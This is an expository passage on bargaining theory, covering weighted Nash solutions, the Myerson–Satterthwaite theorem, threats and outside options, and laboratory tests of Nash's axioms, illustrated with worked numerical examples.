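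In the other version, impatience replaces the risk of breakdown. If the players are equally patient, the algebra is the same with δ in place of 1 − p, and the agreement approaches the Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks. Shorter gaps also remove the advantage of going first, and they are more realistic, since someone who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait before making another.

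Utility and gains mean different things in the two versions. When the parties settle to avoid a breakdown, utility measures attitudes to risk, and gains are measured from what each party would have after a breakdown. When the parties settle because they are impatient, utility measures how much a party would give up to be paid sooner, and gains are measured from what it would get if the talks went on forever. A patient person who hates gambling does badly in the first version and well in the second. Economists who apply the Nash solution must therefore decide why the parties would settle before they can choose the utilities or the disagreement point.

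Hervé Moulin published a game in 1984 that produces the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The players bid for the right to propose first, and the winning bid is a probability. If the other player rejects the proposal, that player can demand anything, but gets it only with the probability that the winner bid. The winner must therefore offer that fraction of the other player's largest possible gain. With the bicycle's price capped at 80, both bid two thirds and the price is 73.33, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires. Binmore and colleagues question whether an auction like this counts as bargaining. Taking turns to make offers is closer to what people do in a street market, which makes Nash's rule the more plausible prediction.

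### The weighted Nash solution

If the players are not equally patient, the alternating offers approach a weighted Nash solution, the agreement that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α),

where the bargaining weight α is between 0 and 1. According to Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten first proposed and axiomatized these solutions in 1972. When two risk-neutral parties divide money, the first gets a fraction α of the surplus. A weight of one half gives the ordinary Nash solution.

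To derive the weights from impatience, write each player's discount factor as δ = e^(−ρτ), where ρ is the discount rate and τ is the time between offers. The conditions for the two proposals become v₁ = δ₁u₁ and u₂ = δ₂v₂. If we raise the first player's gain to the power 1/ρ₁ and the second's to the power 1/ρ₂, moving from one proposal to the other divides one factor by e^τ and multiplies the other by e^τ. Both proposals therefore have the same weighted product, and as τ shrinks they meet where it is largest. The weights are proportional to 1/ρ₁ and 1/ρ₂. Scaled to add up to 1, the first player's weight is

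α = ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂).

For a pie of size 1 and any τ, MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005) gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient player gets 0.02/0.0298, or 0.671, if it goes first and 0.664 if it goes second. Both shares are close to the limiting weight of 0.668, so the order of play hardly matters at these discount factors. In the bicycle sale, a buyer with this weight would pay about 73.

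Only the ratio of the discount rates affects the limit. Players who lose 1 and 2 per cent of the pie's value in a year of haggling would also divide it two to one, even if they expect to finish in an afternoon. People may not notice such small losses, let alone know each other's, so there is reason to doubt they would act on them.

A risk of breakdown makes the weights more equal, and they approach the equal weights of Nash's symmetric solution when that risk is large relative to the discount rates. If the talks break down at a rate λ, Binmore and colleagues find weights proportional to 1/(λ + ρ₁) and 1/(λ + ρ₂). Suppose the discount rates ρ₁ and ρ₂ are 5 and 15 per cent a year, and both parties get nothing after a breakdown. The more patient party gets 75 per cent of the money when λ is zero, 62.5 per cent when λ is 10 per cent a year, and 52.6 per cent when λ is 85 per cent a year.

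The weights also depend on how we write the utilities. A player who values a share x after t rounds at x × 0.98^t makes the same choices between earlier and later payments as one who values it at √x × 0.99^t, because the second expression is almost exactly the square root of the first. If we write the less patient player's utility the second way, the two players in the example have equal discount factors and equal weights, but the less patient one still gets a third because of the square root. We can therefore describe the same disadvantage as either a low weight or a more sharply curved utility function, so we can learn little from a weight without knowing which utilities go with it.

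### Interpreting the weights

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, derived the weights from the number of people on each side. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle is a household of three, whose members each value the household's saving as their own and must all consent. The ordinary Nash solution for these three and the seller maximizes u₁ × u₁ × u₁ × u₂. This is the rule that cubes a single buyer's gain and sets a price of 70, and it gives the buyer a weight of three quarters. Kalai proved that the weighted solutions are exactly those produced by copying the parties in this way.

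This makes a weight easier to picture, but it also shows that a party can often get more under Nash's rule by inventing copies of itself. A review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) describes this as a drawback. For example, a household that sends three negotiators instead of one could pay less for a bicycle, even though its interests haven't changed.

Weights can also reflect which side the parties expect an arbitrator to favour, even when arbitration is very unlikely. In *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, Anbarci, Rong and Roy add to the demand game a small chance that, when the demands clash, an arbitrator steps in and imposes one of them. The chance is smaller when the demands are further apart. Suppose that a landlord and a tenant both think the arbitrator is 60 per cent likely to side with the tenant. Under certain conditions on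 the chance of arbitration, their agreement approaches the weighted Nash solution as that chance falls towards zero, with weights of 0.6 for the tenant and 0.4 for the landlord.

"Bargaining power" can be a misleading name for these weights, because an apparent advantage can hurt the party that has it. Anbarci and colleagues describe Hans Carlsson's version of the demand game, in which the parties sometimes make mistakes and a fixed rule divides any money that neither has claimed. The party entitled to more of the unclaimed money ends up with less overall, plausibly because it can rely on that share and so asks for less.

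A more serious objection is that some weight will fit any efficient agreement from which both parties gain. A bicycle price of 73 implies that the buyer's weight was 0.675, and a price of 91 implies that it was 0.225. An economist who infers the weight from the price therefore can't use that weight to explain the same price. This matters because applied economists commonly assume either Nash's solution or the weighted version, as Peitler notes.

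The theory becomes somewhat testable again if the weight is set using other evidence, such as measured discount rates, or if it must stay the same across deals. With a constant weight, if the buyer who paid 73 and the same seller later trade something with a surplus of 100, the buyer should gain 67.5. Studies of supplier contracts use such restrictions to estimate weights from prices.

### Private information

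The analysis so far assumes that each party knows what the deal is worth to the other. Without that knowledge, the parties may fail to trade even when both would benefit, and no choice of bargaining weights can fix this.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no set of rules can make an object change hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone expects to lose by taking part. They assumed that both parties are risk-neutral and know only their own value for the object, and that the two values are independent and can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges. The theorem covers every form of haggling because any equilibrium of any bargaining game is equivalent to a procedure in which both parties report their values honestly to a coordinator, so it is enough to show that no such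 procedure can achieve this outcome.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the rules always produce an efficient trade. A buyer with a value of 60 then gets the object whenever the seller's value is lower, which happens 60 per cent of the time. To stop this buyer from claiming a value of 59, the rules must leave a buyer at 60 about 0.6 better off than one at 59. A buyer at 59 must be about 0.59 better off than one at 58, and so on down to zero. These differences add up to 18, the entire gain that trading with this buyer creates on average. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so the rules must give each party the whole gain from trade to keep both honest. Averaged over all values, that gain is 16.67, but the two parties together must receive 33.33, so the outsider would have to contribute the other 16.67.

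Without a subsidy, the best possible rules here allow trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game that achieves this. Both parties write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the seller writes two thirds of their value plus 25, and the buyer writes two thirds of theirs plus 8.33. A seller with a value of 60 asks for 65. A buyer with a value of 100 offers 75, so they trade at 70. A buyer with a value of 80 offers only 61.67, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from any price between 60 and 80. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties lose only 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

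More time does not remove the loss. A sale delayed until it has lost a tenth of its value is no better than a 90 per cent chance of a sale today, so the same limit applies. Delay can still reveal information, since some people lose less by waiting than others. Rubinstein (1985) returned to alternating offers in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences*, where the first player doesn't know how patient the second is. The outcome depends on the first player's initial belief. If the first player thinks the second is probably impatient, the first makes an offer that only an impatient player would accept. A patient player refuses and gets better terms a round later.

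The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then perfectly efficient, but it no longer is if there is even a small chance of the values in between.

Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on who owns what at the start. *An extension of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem* (Lu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1987 result by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer that efficient trade is possible when the parties start with roughly equal shares of the object. A half-owner doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling, so they don't know whether to understate or overstate the object's value. Lu and Wang add the case of two river users who can each have too much water. An upstream user who exaggerates their needs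 may be stuck with water they don't want. In their model, efficient trade is possible if and only if the upstream user starts with sufficiently more water than the downstream user.

The assumption that the parties are indifferent to risk also matters. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if how much they value the object depends enough on their wealth. An earlier version of the paper explains that when the two values are close, efficiency requires a lottery over who gets the object, and adjusting the odds to the parties' reports can give them a reason to report honestly. However, buyers and sellers rarely settle a price by lottery.

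Harsanyi and Selten had extended Nash's rule to private information in 1972. They treated each version of a party that the other thinks possible, known as a type, as a separate bargainer, and used the type's probability as its weight. Suppose that one party to the division of 100 dollars has linear utility, and that the other is equally likely to have linear or square-root utility. If both types must accept the same terms, the rule maximizes

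(100 − x) × x^(1/2) × (√x)^(1/2),

which gives the second party $42.86. This lies between the $50 that a linear type would get if the other party knew its preferences and the $33.33 that a square-root type would get.

In 1984 Myerson proposed a different extension, in which the parties negotiate over the rules for trading and consider only rules that make honesty worthwhile. One of his axioms covers problems where each party has rules it would clearly impose if it were in charge. If tossing a coin to decide who is in charge is efficient, the axiom makes the coin toss a solution. A version of independence of irrelevant alternatives extends this to other problems. With full information, the result is Nash's solution, for much the same reason as in Moulin's proof from midpoint domination. With private information, a party also has to avoid revealing what it knows through the rules it requests.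 For example, a seller who would accept a low price cannot openly ask for rules that suit such sellers, and has to ask for rules that a seller with a high value might also have wanted.

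## Disagreement points, threats and outside options

Nash's rule measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, but talks can fail in more than one way. Suppose Ines and Omar own a café that could earn 100 a day but stays closed until they agree how to share the money. Meanwhile, Ines earns 20 a day baking at home, and Omar earns nothing. Ines could leave the partnership for good and take a job that pays 30 a day, which would still leave Omar with nothing. She could also threaten to withhold her part of the rent. That would cost her 10 a day in penalties and cost Omar, who signed the lease, 30.

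If neither party minds risk, the Nash solution gives each what they would have without a deal, plus half of the surplus. If the disagreement point is their incomes during the dispute, Ines gets 20 + 40 = 60. If it is what they would have if she took the job, she gets 30 + 35 = 65. If she would carry out her threat, the disagreement point is (10, −30) and the surplus is 120, so she gets 10 + 60 = 70. The axioms take the disagreement point as given, so they can't be used to decide which of these answers is right.

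As with alternating offers, the right disagreement point depends on why the parties would settle. In their 1989 survey of strategic models, Binmore and colleagues measure gains from the parties' incomes during the talks if delay is the main pressure to settle, as in a strike. If the main pressure is the risk that talks break down, they measure gains from what each party would have after a breakdown. A party's outside option, which is what it could get by choosing to leave, usually differs from both. Threats matter only if the parties can commit themselves to carrying them out.

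### Nash's model of threats

Nash took the disagreement point as fixed in his 1950 paper, but in 1953 he let the parties choose it. Each party first commits to a threat, which is an action it will take if they fail to agree. They then play the demand game, with slight uncertainty about what is feasible, and the two threats determine what they get if their demands are incompatible. Since this game leads to the Nash solution, both parties can work out in advance which agreement will follow from any pair of threats.

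Omar could also threaten to report Ines's home kitchen to the health inspectors. Reporting her would cost her 15 a day and cost him 5 in time and fees. The table shows what each of them would earn if they failed to agree, with Ines's share of the 100 under the resulting agreement in brackets.

| | Omar does nothing | Omar reports the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ines pays the rent | 20, 0 (60) | 5, −5 (55) |
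| Ines withholds the rent | 10, −30 (70) | −5, −35 (65) |

If d₁ and d₂ are their incomes without a deal, Ines's share is

(100 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Only the difference between the two incomes matters, so a threat helps the person who makes it if it would hurt the other person more than it would hurt them. Withholding the rent raises Ines's share by 10, and reporting the kitchen raises Omar's by 5, whatever the other person does. Both make their threats, and they agree on 65 for Ines and 35 for Omar. Neither threat is carried out, but if they failed to agree, both would now be worse off than under any other outcome in the table.

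In other examples, a party's best threat may depend on what the other party threatens. Any change in the agreement that helps one party hurts the other, so choosing threats resembles playing a zero-sum game such as poker. Von Neumann had shown that each player in such a game can guarantee at least a certain result, if necessary by choosing at random between actions. For the same reason, all equilibria of Nash's threat game lead to the same agreement.

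### Whether threats bind

Once the talks have failed, Ines would save 10 a day by paying the rent, and Omar would save 5 by leaving the inspectors alone. If they cannot commit to carrying out their threats, each can ignore the other's. The disagreement point is then (20, 0) again, and Ines gets 60.

Nash recognized this problem and assumed that something forces the parties to carry out their threats. For instance, Ines might lock the rent money in an account she cannot open unless they reach a deal. Such devices exist but are hard to arrange, and the other party has to know about them in time.

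Commitments can also cause the talks to fail. Binmore and colleagues describe Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which the parties commit themselves to demands before they know the penalty for backing down. They may end up with incompatible demands that neither will abandon. A larger penalty does not necessarily make this less likely. In Nash's model, by contrast, the parties can make terrible threats and still be almost certain to agree.

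Nash's threat model is more plausible for parties who deal with each other repeatedly, such as neighbors or long-term business partners, than for strangers haggling over a bicycle. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) study two parties who play the same game many times and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. A party that harms itself by carrying out a threat today may make up the loss through better terms later.

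Other theorists doubt that a single disagreement point can describe a conflict. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, let the agreement depend on both the status quo and the threat point. For Ines and Omar, these could be (20, 0) and (−5, −35). They also drop the symmetry axiom and get a class of solutions instead of one simple formula. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics let the disagreement point depend on the set of possible agreements, since people may fight harder when there is more to win. In their model, the parties in effect reach a series of partial agreements, each reflecting their relative power.

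Nash's model also leaves out the resources people use up in preparing for a conflict. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) ran an experiment in which subjects could invest in production or in protection, and if they failed to agree, the winner took everything. Most invested too much in preparing for disagreement, yet many then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more.

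### The outside-option principle

Leaving for good differs from Ines's threat about the rent because a party may actually want to leave. Suppose two equally patient people have 100 to divide and neither earns anything while they talk. One of them can leave at any time and get 30 elsewhere, which leaves the other with nothing.

If we use (30, 0) as the disagreement point, the person with the outside option gets 65. But with rapid alternating offers, that person would get about 50 even without the option, and would do worse by leaving to collect 30. The other person can therefore ignore any threat to leave, and the division stays at about 50 each.

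An option of 60 is different, because its holder would rather leave than accept 50. The other person has to offer 60, but has no reason to offer more. If the holder refuses 60 and asks for 80, the other can refuse and offer 60 again. The holder therefore gets 60, whereas using (60, 0) as the disagreement point would give the holder 80.

| Outside option | Holder's share if the option is the disagreement payoff | Holder's share if the option is only a lower limit |
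|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

Economists call this the outside-option principle. An option has no effect unless it is worth more than its holder would get without it, in which case the holder gets just the option's value. Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton proved a version of this in 1988 for alternating offers. If the money loses a tenth of its value after each refusal, someone with an option of 60 gets 60 when the other person makes the first offer. When the holder makes the first offer, the holder gets 64, because the other person expects 40 in the next round and so will accept 36 now.

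If both people have outside options, say 30 and 40, they still divide the money equally, because neither would do better by leaving. If these options were the disagreement point, they would get 45 and 55. If the options add up to more than 100, there is no agreement that both would accept.

The principle assumes that people choose whether to leave the talks. If the talks might instead end by chance, and the same person would then get 30 and the other nothing, 30 belongs in the disagreement point. When that risk is the main reason to settle, the person gets 65. The same is true if both have to make a single binding demand, as in Nash's demand game. Economists therefore can't tell whether to predict 50 or 65 if they know only that someone could get 30 elsewhere.

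A rival buyer for the bicycle can give the seller an outside option. A rival who would pay at most 75 does not change the price of 80, but one who would pay up to 90 raises it to 90 if the seller can make the two buyers compete openly. If the seller has to negotiate with one buyer at a time, threatening to switch to this rival gains nothing, because the rival would agree to only 75, halfway between the seller's minimum of 60 and the rival's maximum of 90.

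### When a party can leave

The principle also depends on when a party can leave. In the model above, the holder can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other person always has a chance to make a better one. Shaked studied what happens if the holder can instead leave just after the other person refuses the holder's offer, which lets the holder present that offer as final. He had in mind markets where people make binding deals quickly over the telephone.

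With an option of 60 and very short gaps between offers, the holder may get anything from about 60 to almost the whole 100. The other person accepts very little if both expect the holder to leave after a refusal, but otherwise the threat to leave is not credible. Binmore and colleagues emphasize how much this small change in the rules matters. They also found it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, although in a model not strictly comparable.

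Sloof (2005) tested the effect of timing in an experiment. In one game, which resembled a bazaar, only the person responding to an offer could leave. In the other, which resembled a telephone market, the person making the offer could also leave after a refusal, which should make the responder's threat of delay almost worthless. Theory predicts that the first person to make an offer will get significantly more in the telephone market. The results agreed with this prediction once Sloof allowed for a substantial fraction of subjects who disliked unequal divisions.

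### The 1989 experiment

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside-option principle against the common practice of using outside options as the disagreement point. Pairs of subjects made alternating offers to divide £7, which shrank by a tenth after each refusal. The player who received the first offer could refuse it and leave with an outside option worth nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version.

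If we ignore the small advantage of going first, both theories predict that this player gets £3.50 when the option is worth nothing. If the option is the disagreement payoff, the player should get £4.50 when the option is worth £2 and £5.50 when it is worth £4. Under the outside-option principle, the player should still get £3.50 when the option is worth £2, and £4 when it is worth £4.

The outside-option principle fit the results better. Agreements stayed close to an equal division when the option was worth nothing or £2. When it was worth £4, the player who held it usually got about £4. This last result is especially hard to reconcile with the common practice, which predicts £5.50 for that player.

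The experiment is weaker evidence about why people behaved this way. Subjects who thought equal shares were fair, and departed from them only to stop the other player from leaving, would have reached the same agreements without reasoning about credible threats. Their motive matters for predictions, because people who divide equally out of habit might not do so when much more money is at stake or when the parties are clearly unequal.

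In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) tested the theory more broadly by varying the cost of delay, the outside options, the probability that the talks would end, and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and pairs often wasted money they could have shared. Subjects without an outside option asked for more than the theory predicted, and subjects with one seemed to expect this. Still, behavior tended to differ more between games where the theory predicted larger differences. The theory therefore predicted the direction of an effect better than it predicted what each person would get.

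### Separating weights from fallbacks

Economists who study real negotiations usually observe the agreement but not the bargaining weights or the disagreement point. Suppose two parties divide 100 into 60 and 40. The first party may have a bargaining weight of 0.6 and a disagreement payoff of zero. Or the parties may have equal weights, but the first earns 20 while the talks continue, so it gets 20 plus half of the remaining 80, which is also 60.

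Many other combinations fit too. If the first party's fallback is d and the second has none, the first party gets

d + α(100 − d),

where α is its bargaining weight. A fallback of 40 with a weight of one third also gives 60. So does an outside option of 60 with equal weights and no income during the talks. If we see only one agreement, the choice between these explanations is an assumption.

To tell the explanations apart, we need to see how the first party's share responds to changes. The table shows that share under three of the explanations, first when the amount to divide doubles and then when the party's fallback or outside option improves by 10.

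| Explanation of the 60 to 40 split | Share when there is 200 to divide | Share of 100 when the alternative improves by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.6, no fallback | 120 | 64 |
| Equal weights, income of 20 during the talks | 110 | 65 |
| Equal weights, outside option of 60 | 100 | 70 |

Doubling the amount separates the explanations clearly, as long as the weights and alternatives stay the same. Improving the fallback separates the first two by only 1, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. Changing the second party's alternative can also help distinguish the explanations. If the second party could leave for 10 instead of nothing, the division would stay the same under all three. If it earned 10 during the talks, a first party with a weight of 0.6 and no fallback would see its share fall to 54, and one with equal weight and an income of 20 would see it fall to 55. A first party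 with an outside option of 60 would still get 60, because it would leave rather than accept less. Economists can also look for direct evidence, such as accounts of what each side earned during earlier disputes, or loans that show how costly delay would be.

A change in circumstances may affect the weights and the fallback together, however. If talks break down at a rate λ and the first party's discount rate is ρ₁, Binmore and colleagues show that a payoff of b₁ after a breakdown counts as a fallback of only

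λb₁/(λ + ρ₁).

The party receives b₁ only after some delay, so b₁ is worth less than it would be today. Suppose that the first party would get 20 after a breakdown and the second nothing, and that their discount rates are 5 and 15 per cent a year. With no risk of breakdown, the first party has no fallback and a weight of 0.75, so it gets 75. At a breakdown rate of 10 per cent a year, its fallback is 13.33 and its weight is 0.625, so it gets 67.50. At 85 per cent a year, its fallback is 18.89 and its weight is 0.526, so it gets 61.58. A greater risk of breakdown improves this party's fallback but reduces its share, because its greater patience matters less. An economist who kept the weight fixed would wrongly predict a rise in its share.

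People may also respond too little to a fallback that does belong in the disagreement point. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs before they bargained. In about a quarter of cases, one subject's disagreement payoff was more than half the money available, so an equal split would have left that subject worse off than no deal. Even so, subjects responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts. An economist who saw only these agreements might mistake the disagreement payoffs for outside options that were too small to matter.

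## Laboratory tests

Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects responded too little to their disagreement payoffs, but that result alone does not show which of Nash's axioms people follow. In 1974, Nydegger and Owen tested several of the axioms separately. Sixty male undergraduates bargained in pairs across a table, with ten pairs in each of three versions of the experiment.

In the simplest version, a pair got a dollar if they could agree on how to divide it. All ten pairs took 50 cents each, as efficiency and symmetry require. In another version, one student could receive no more than 60 cents. All ten pairs still divided the dollar equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the student with the limit 37.5 cents and the other 62.5.

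The remaining ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one student and 1 cent each to the other. If cents measure utility, this is the original problem with one student's payoffs multiplied by 1.2 and the other's by 0.6. By scale invariance, each student should get 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 to the other. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the student whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents.

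An equal division of the money explains all thirty agreements. This weakens the support for symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because people who divide money equally will satisfy both. The students also could not make side payments. If they could have, one student could have cashed all 60 chips for $1.20 and given half the money to the other. That would have been both the Nash solution and an equal division of the money. The failure of scale invariance therefore matters most when people have no easy way to compensate each other.

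### Paying in lottery tickets

Nydegger and Owen treated cents as utility, which is right only for risk-neutral people. If two subjects divide $10 into $6 and $4, Nash's theory may have failed, or the one with $4 may be more risk-averse. Differences in risk aversion could hardly have led all ten pairs to exactly 40 cents each, but they make less uniform results hard to interpret.

In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) explain how to get around the problem with a method they first used in 1979. Each subject has a personal prize, and the pair divides 100 lottery tickets. Someone with 40 tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning their own prize and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. Since each person faces only two possible outcomes, we can give the better one a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. By the definition of utility, 40 tickets are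 then worth 0.4 to both a cautious person and a keen gambler.

The experimenter therefore knows the feasible set without measuring anyone's attitude to risk. This set is a symmetric triangle, and raising one person's prize from $1 to $4 only changes the unit of that person's utility, so Nash's rule gives each person 50 tickets whatever the prizes are. The method assumes that people's choices between gambles fit standard utility theory and that they care only about their own winnings.

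### Knowing the other person's prize

In Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, subjects typed messages to anonymous opponents from separate computer terminals. Everyone played four games, two with a $1 prize for each player and two with prizes of $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each person knew only their own.

Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally in every game, while those who knew both prizes did so only when the prizes were equal. When players knew that the prizes differed, the one with the smaller prize received, on average, 35 more tickets than their opponent in one game and 22 more in the other. A difference of 50 would have equalized their expected winnings. Learning the size of the other player's prize changes neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point, so under Nash's theory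 it should not have affected the agreement.

The equal division of tickets among players who knew less could mean that they followed Nash's rule or just that they shared the tickets equally. To find out, Roth and Malouf had another 46 pairs divide chips worth money. In some games, the first player could have up to 150 chips, but each chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first. Nash's rule gives them 75 and 37.5. Players who knew only the value of their own chips could still see this trade-off, yet most pairs took 50 chips each. Scale invariance therefore failed even when players could not compare their earnings in money.

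In the chip games, when both players knew that one player's chips were worth 1 cent each and the other's 3 cents, the player with the 1-cent chips received on average between 35 and 52 more chips. Nine tenths of the efficient agreements fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, list experiments that found a tendency towards equal money, including one from 1982 by Roth and Keith Murnighan. They note that the strength of this tendency seems to depend on what people know about each other's payoffs.

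Two other axioms did better in the chip games. Forbidding the second player to have more than 60 chips made no significant difference, which supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. About 93 per cent of the agreements were efficient, as the efficiency axiom predicts. Roth and Malouf also report a lottery game in which one person could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, with neither gaining at the other's expense. The egalitarian solution gives them 30 each and wastes the rest. Only one of 19 pairs gave up tickets for equality in this way, while 17 chose 60 and 30, which is the Nash solution.

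### Bargaining over hens and eggs

Navarro and Veszteg ran a larger test with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, and the subjects changed partners every round. They could chat, make offers in any order, and calculate both sides' earnings from any proposal. Each hen laid one or two eggs, and each egg was worth one euro cent in Paris or one yen in Tokyo. The twelve versions of the task differed in the number of eggs, the hens each person would have without a deal, and a tax on high earnings.

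| Axiom | What happened |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 86 per cent of pairs agreed, and 99 per cent of agreements used all 150 hens |
| Symmetry | 94 of 105 pairs with identical positions divided the hens equally |
| Scale invariance | People whose hens laid an extra egg received about 16 fewer hens |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A tax that left the usual agreement available had no significant effect |

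Scale invariance fails most visibly in a version where one person's hens laid two eggs each, the other's laid one, and each person would have 30 hens without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 75 hens each. In the most common agreement, the person whose hens laid two eggs took 50 hens and the other took 100, so both earned 100 eggs.

The data also support individual monotonicity, the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky used instead of independence. When a tax made the usual equal division impossible, the taxed person earned about 11 units less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still doesn't fit the data, because it also requires scale invariance. The next table compares five rules. "Equal money" gives both people the same earnings, whereas the egalitarian solution gives them the same gain over having no deal.

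| Rule | Agreements that matched it | Average distance from the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages overlap because several rules often predict the same agreement. The equal-money rule matched far more agreements than Nash's rule did, but Nash's rule was closer on average, because the agreements that did not equalize earnings often left them far apart.

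The deal-me-out rule came closest to the results. It divides the money equally unless that would leave someone with less than their no-deal payoff, in which case that person gets exactly that payoff. The outside-option principle works the same way, and the rule also fits the 1989 experiment with outside options. A defender of Nash could point out that Navarro and Veszteg's subjects could quit at any moment, so their no-deal payoffs resembled outside options, but that would not explain why people with better hens received fewer of them.

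It also would not explain why some people accepted less than they could have had by quitting. In five of the versions, an equal division of the money would have left one person worse off than no deal. When that loss was 17 per cent of the person's no-deal payoff, 32 per cent of agreements still divided the money equally. The share fell to about 19 per cent when the loss was 44 per cent, and to zero when it was 62 per cent. Nash and most of his successors assumed that people would reject any deal that left them worse off, and thought this too obvious to need testing.

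Giving people different bargaining weights would not help much. After allowing for the differences between versions, Navarro and Veszteg found that hardly anyone had a personal advantage or disadvantage of more than 10 hens. The main results also held among another 84 people who divided tokens instead of hens.

How the surplus is described can also affect agreements. In *Bargaining over a jointly produced pie* (Takeuchi, Veszteg and colleagues, 2022), people bargained over money they had produced together. Their agreements were more proportional to each person's input when the experimenters expressed the surplus as proportional to inputs, and closer to the Nash solution when they expressed it as a fixed amount on top of the inputs. This supports Roemer's complaint that a theory based only on utilities leaves out who contributed what.

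When three people bargain, two may be able to make a deal without the third, so Nash's rule no longer applies directly. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, therefore tested the core, the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by acting on its own. They found that the bargainers ignored the weakest coalition.

### Changing the disagreement payoffs

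When two risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum of money, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all predict that raising one person's disagreement payoff by 10 will raise that person's share by 5 and lower the other's by 5. Experiments on disagreement payoffs therefore test a prediction that most of the rival theories share. They also matter more for applied economics than the chip experiments do, because firms can usually compensate each other in money.

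*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) found that people responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in both their own disagreement payoff and their opponent's. Unequal bargaining weights can't explain this. If a person has a weight of 0.7, raising their own disagreement payoff by 10 should raise their share by 3, and raising their opponent's by 10 should lower it by 7. The sizes of the two effects should add up to 10 whatever the weight is, but in the experiment they added up to about half of that. Standard forms of risk aversion can't explain the result either, because they leave the total unchanged or increase it.

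In their later experiment, subjects earned their disagreement payoffs. The response to these payoffs was weakest in Nash's demand game, where each side makes one demand without knowing the other's. An equal split is attractive there because it is the easiest division for both to expect. The response was stronger in free-form bargaining, but still smaller than predicted. It came close to the predicted level only when people could bargain freely and one of them would have lost money from an equal split.

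This seems to conflict with the hen experiment, where some people agreed to lose money. One possible reason is that Navarro and Veszteg assigned the no-deal payoffs at random, so the favored person may have felt less entitled to insist on them. A 1985 study by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, as described by Anbarci and Feltovich, makes this explanation less certain. In that study, letting people win the stronger position in a game of skill made only a minor difference by itself. People used their advantage more when the instructions also made clear that this was acceptable.

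### Fairness, stakes and experience

A defender of Nash can reply that these experiments measured the wrong utilities. If people care about how their winnings compare with their partner's, neither money nor lottery tickets fully measure what they want. Nash's rule might predict the agreements correctly if the utilities included these concerns. The effect of knowing the other person's prize fits this explanation well, and Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that a simple model of concern for others could account for their main results.

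Almost any agreement looks like a Nash solution if we can choose the right taste for fairness afterwards. To test the idea, an experimenter would have to measure that taste in one task and use it to predict agreements in another. A simple dislike of inequality may not be enough to explain the agreements people reach. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which people had to demand either 85 per cent of the money or a more moderate share. People were less likely to demand 85 per cent when the alternative was exactly 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. The equal split therefore attracted them more than a demand of 45 per cent did, even though demanding 45 per cent is more generous.

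The sums were also small. In the Paris hen experiment, the cheapest sacrifice for equality cost 15 to 20 cents, and participants chose equality less often as its price rose. People might behave very differently with a year's salary at stake. Moderate changes in the stakes made little difference to Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 results, but we cannot infer much about a corporate merger from such changes.

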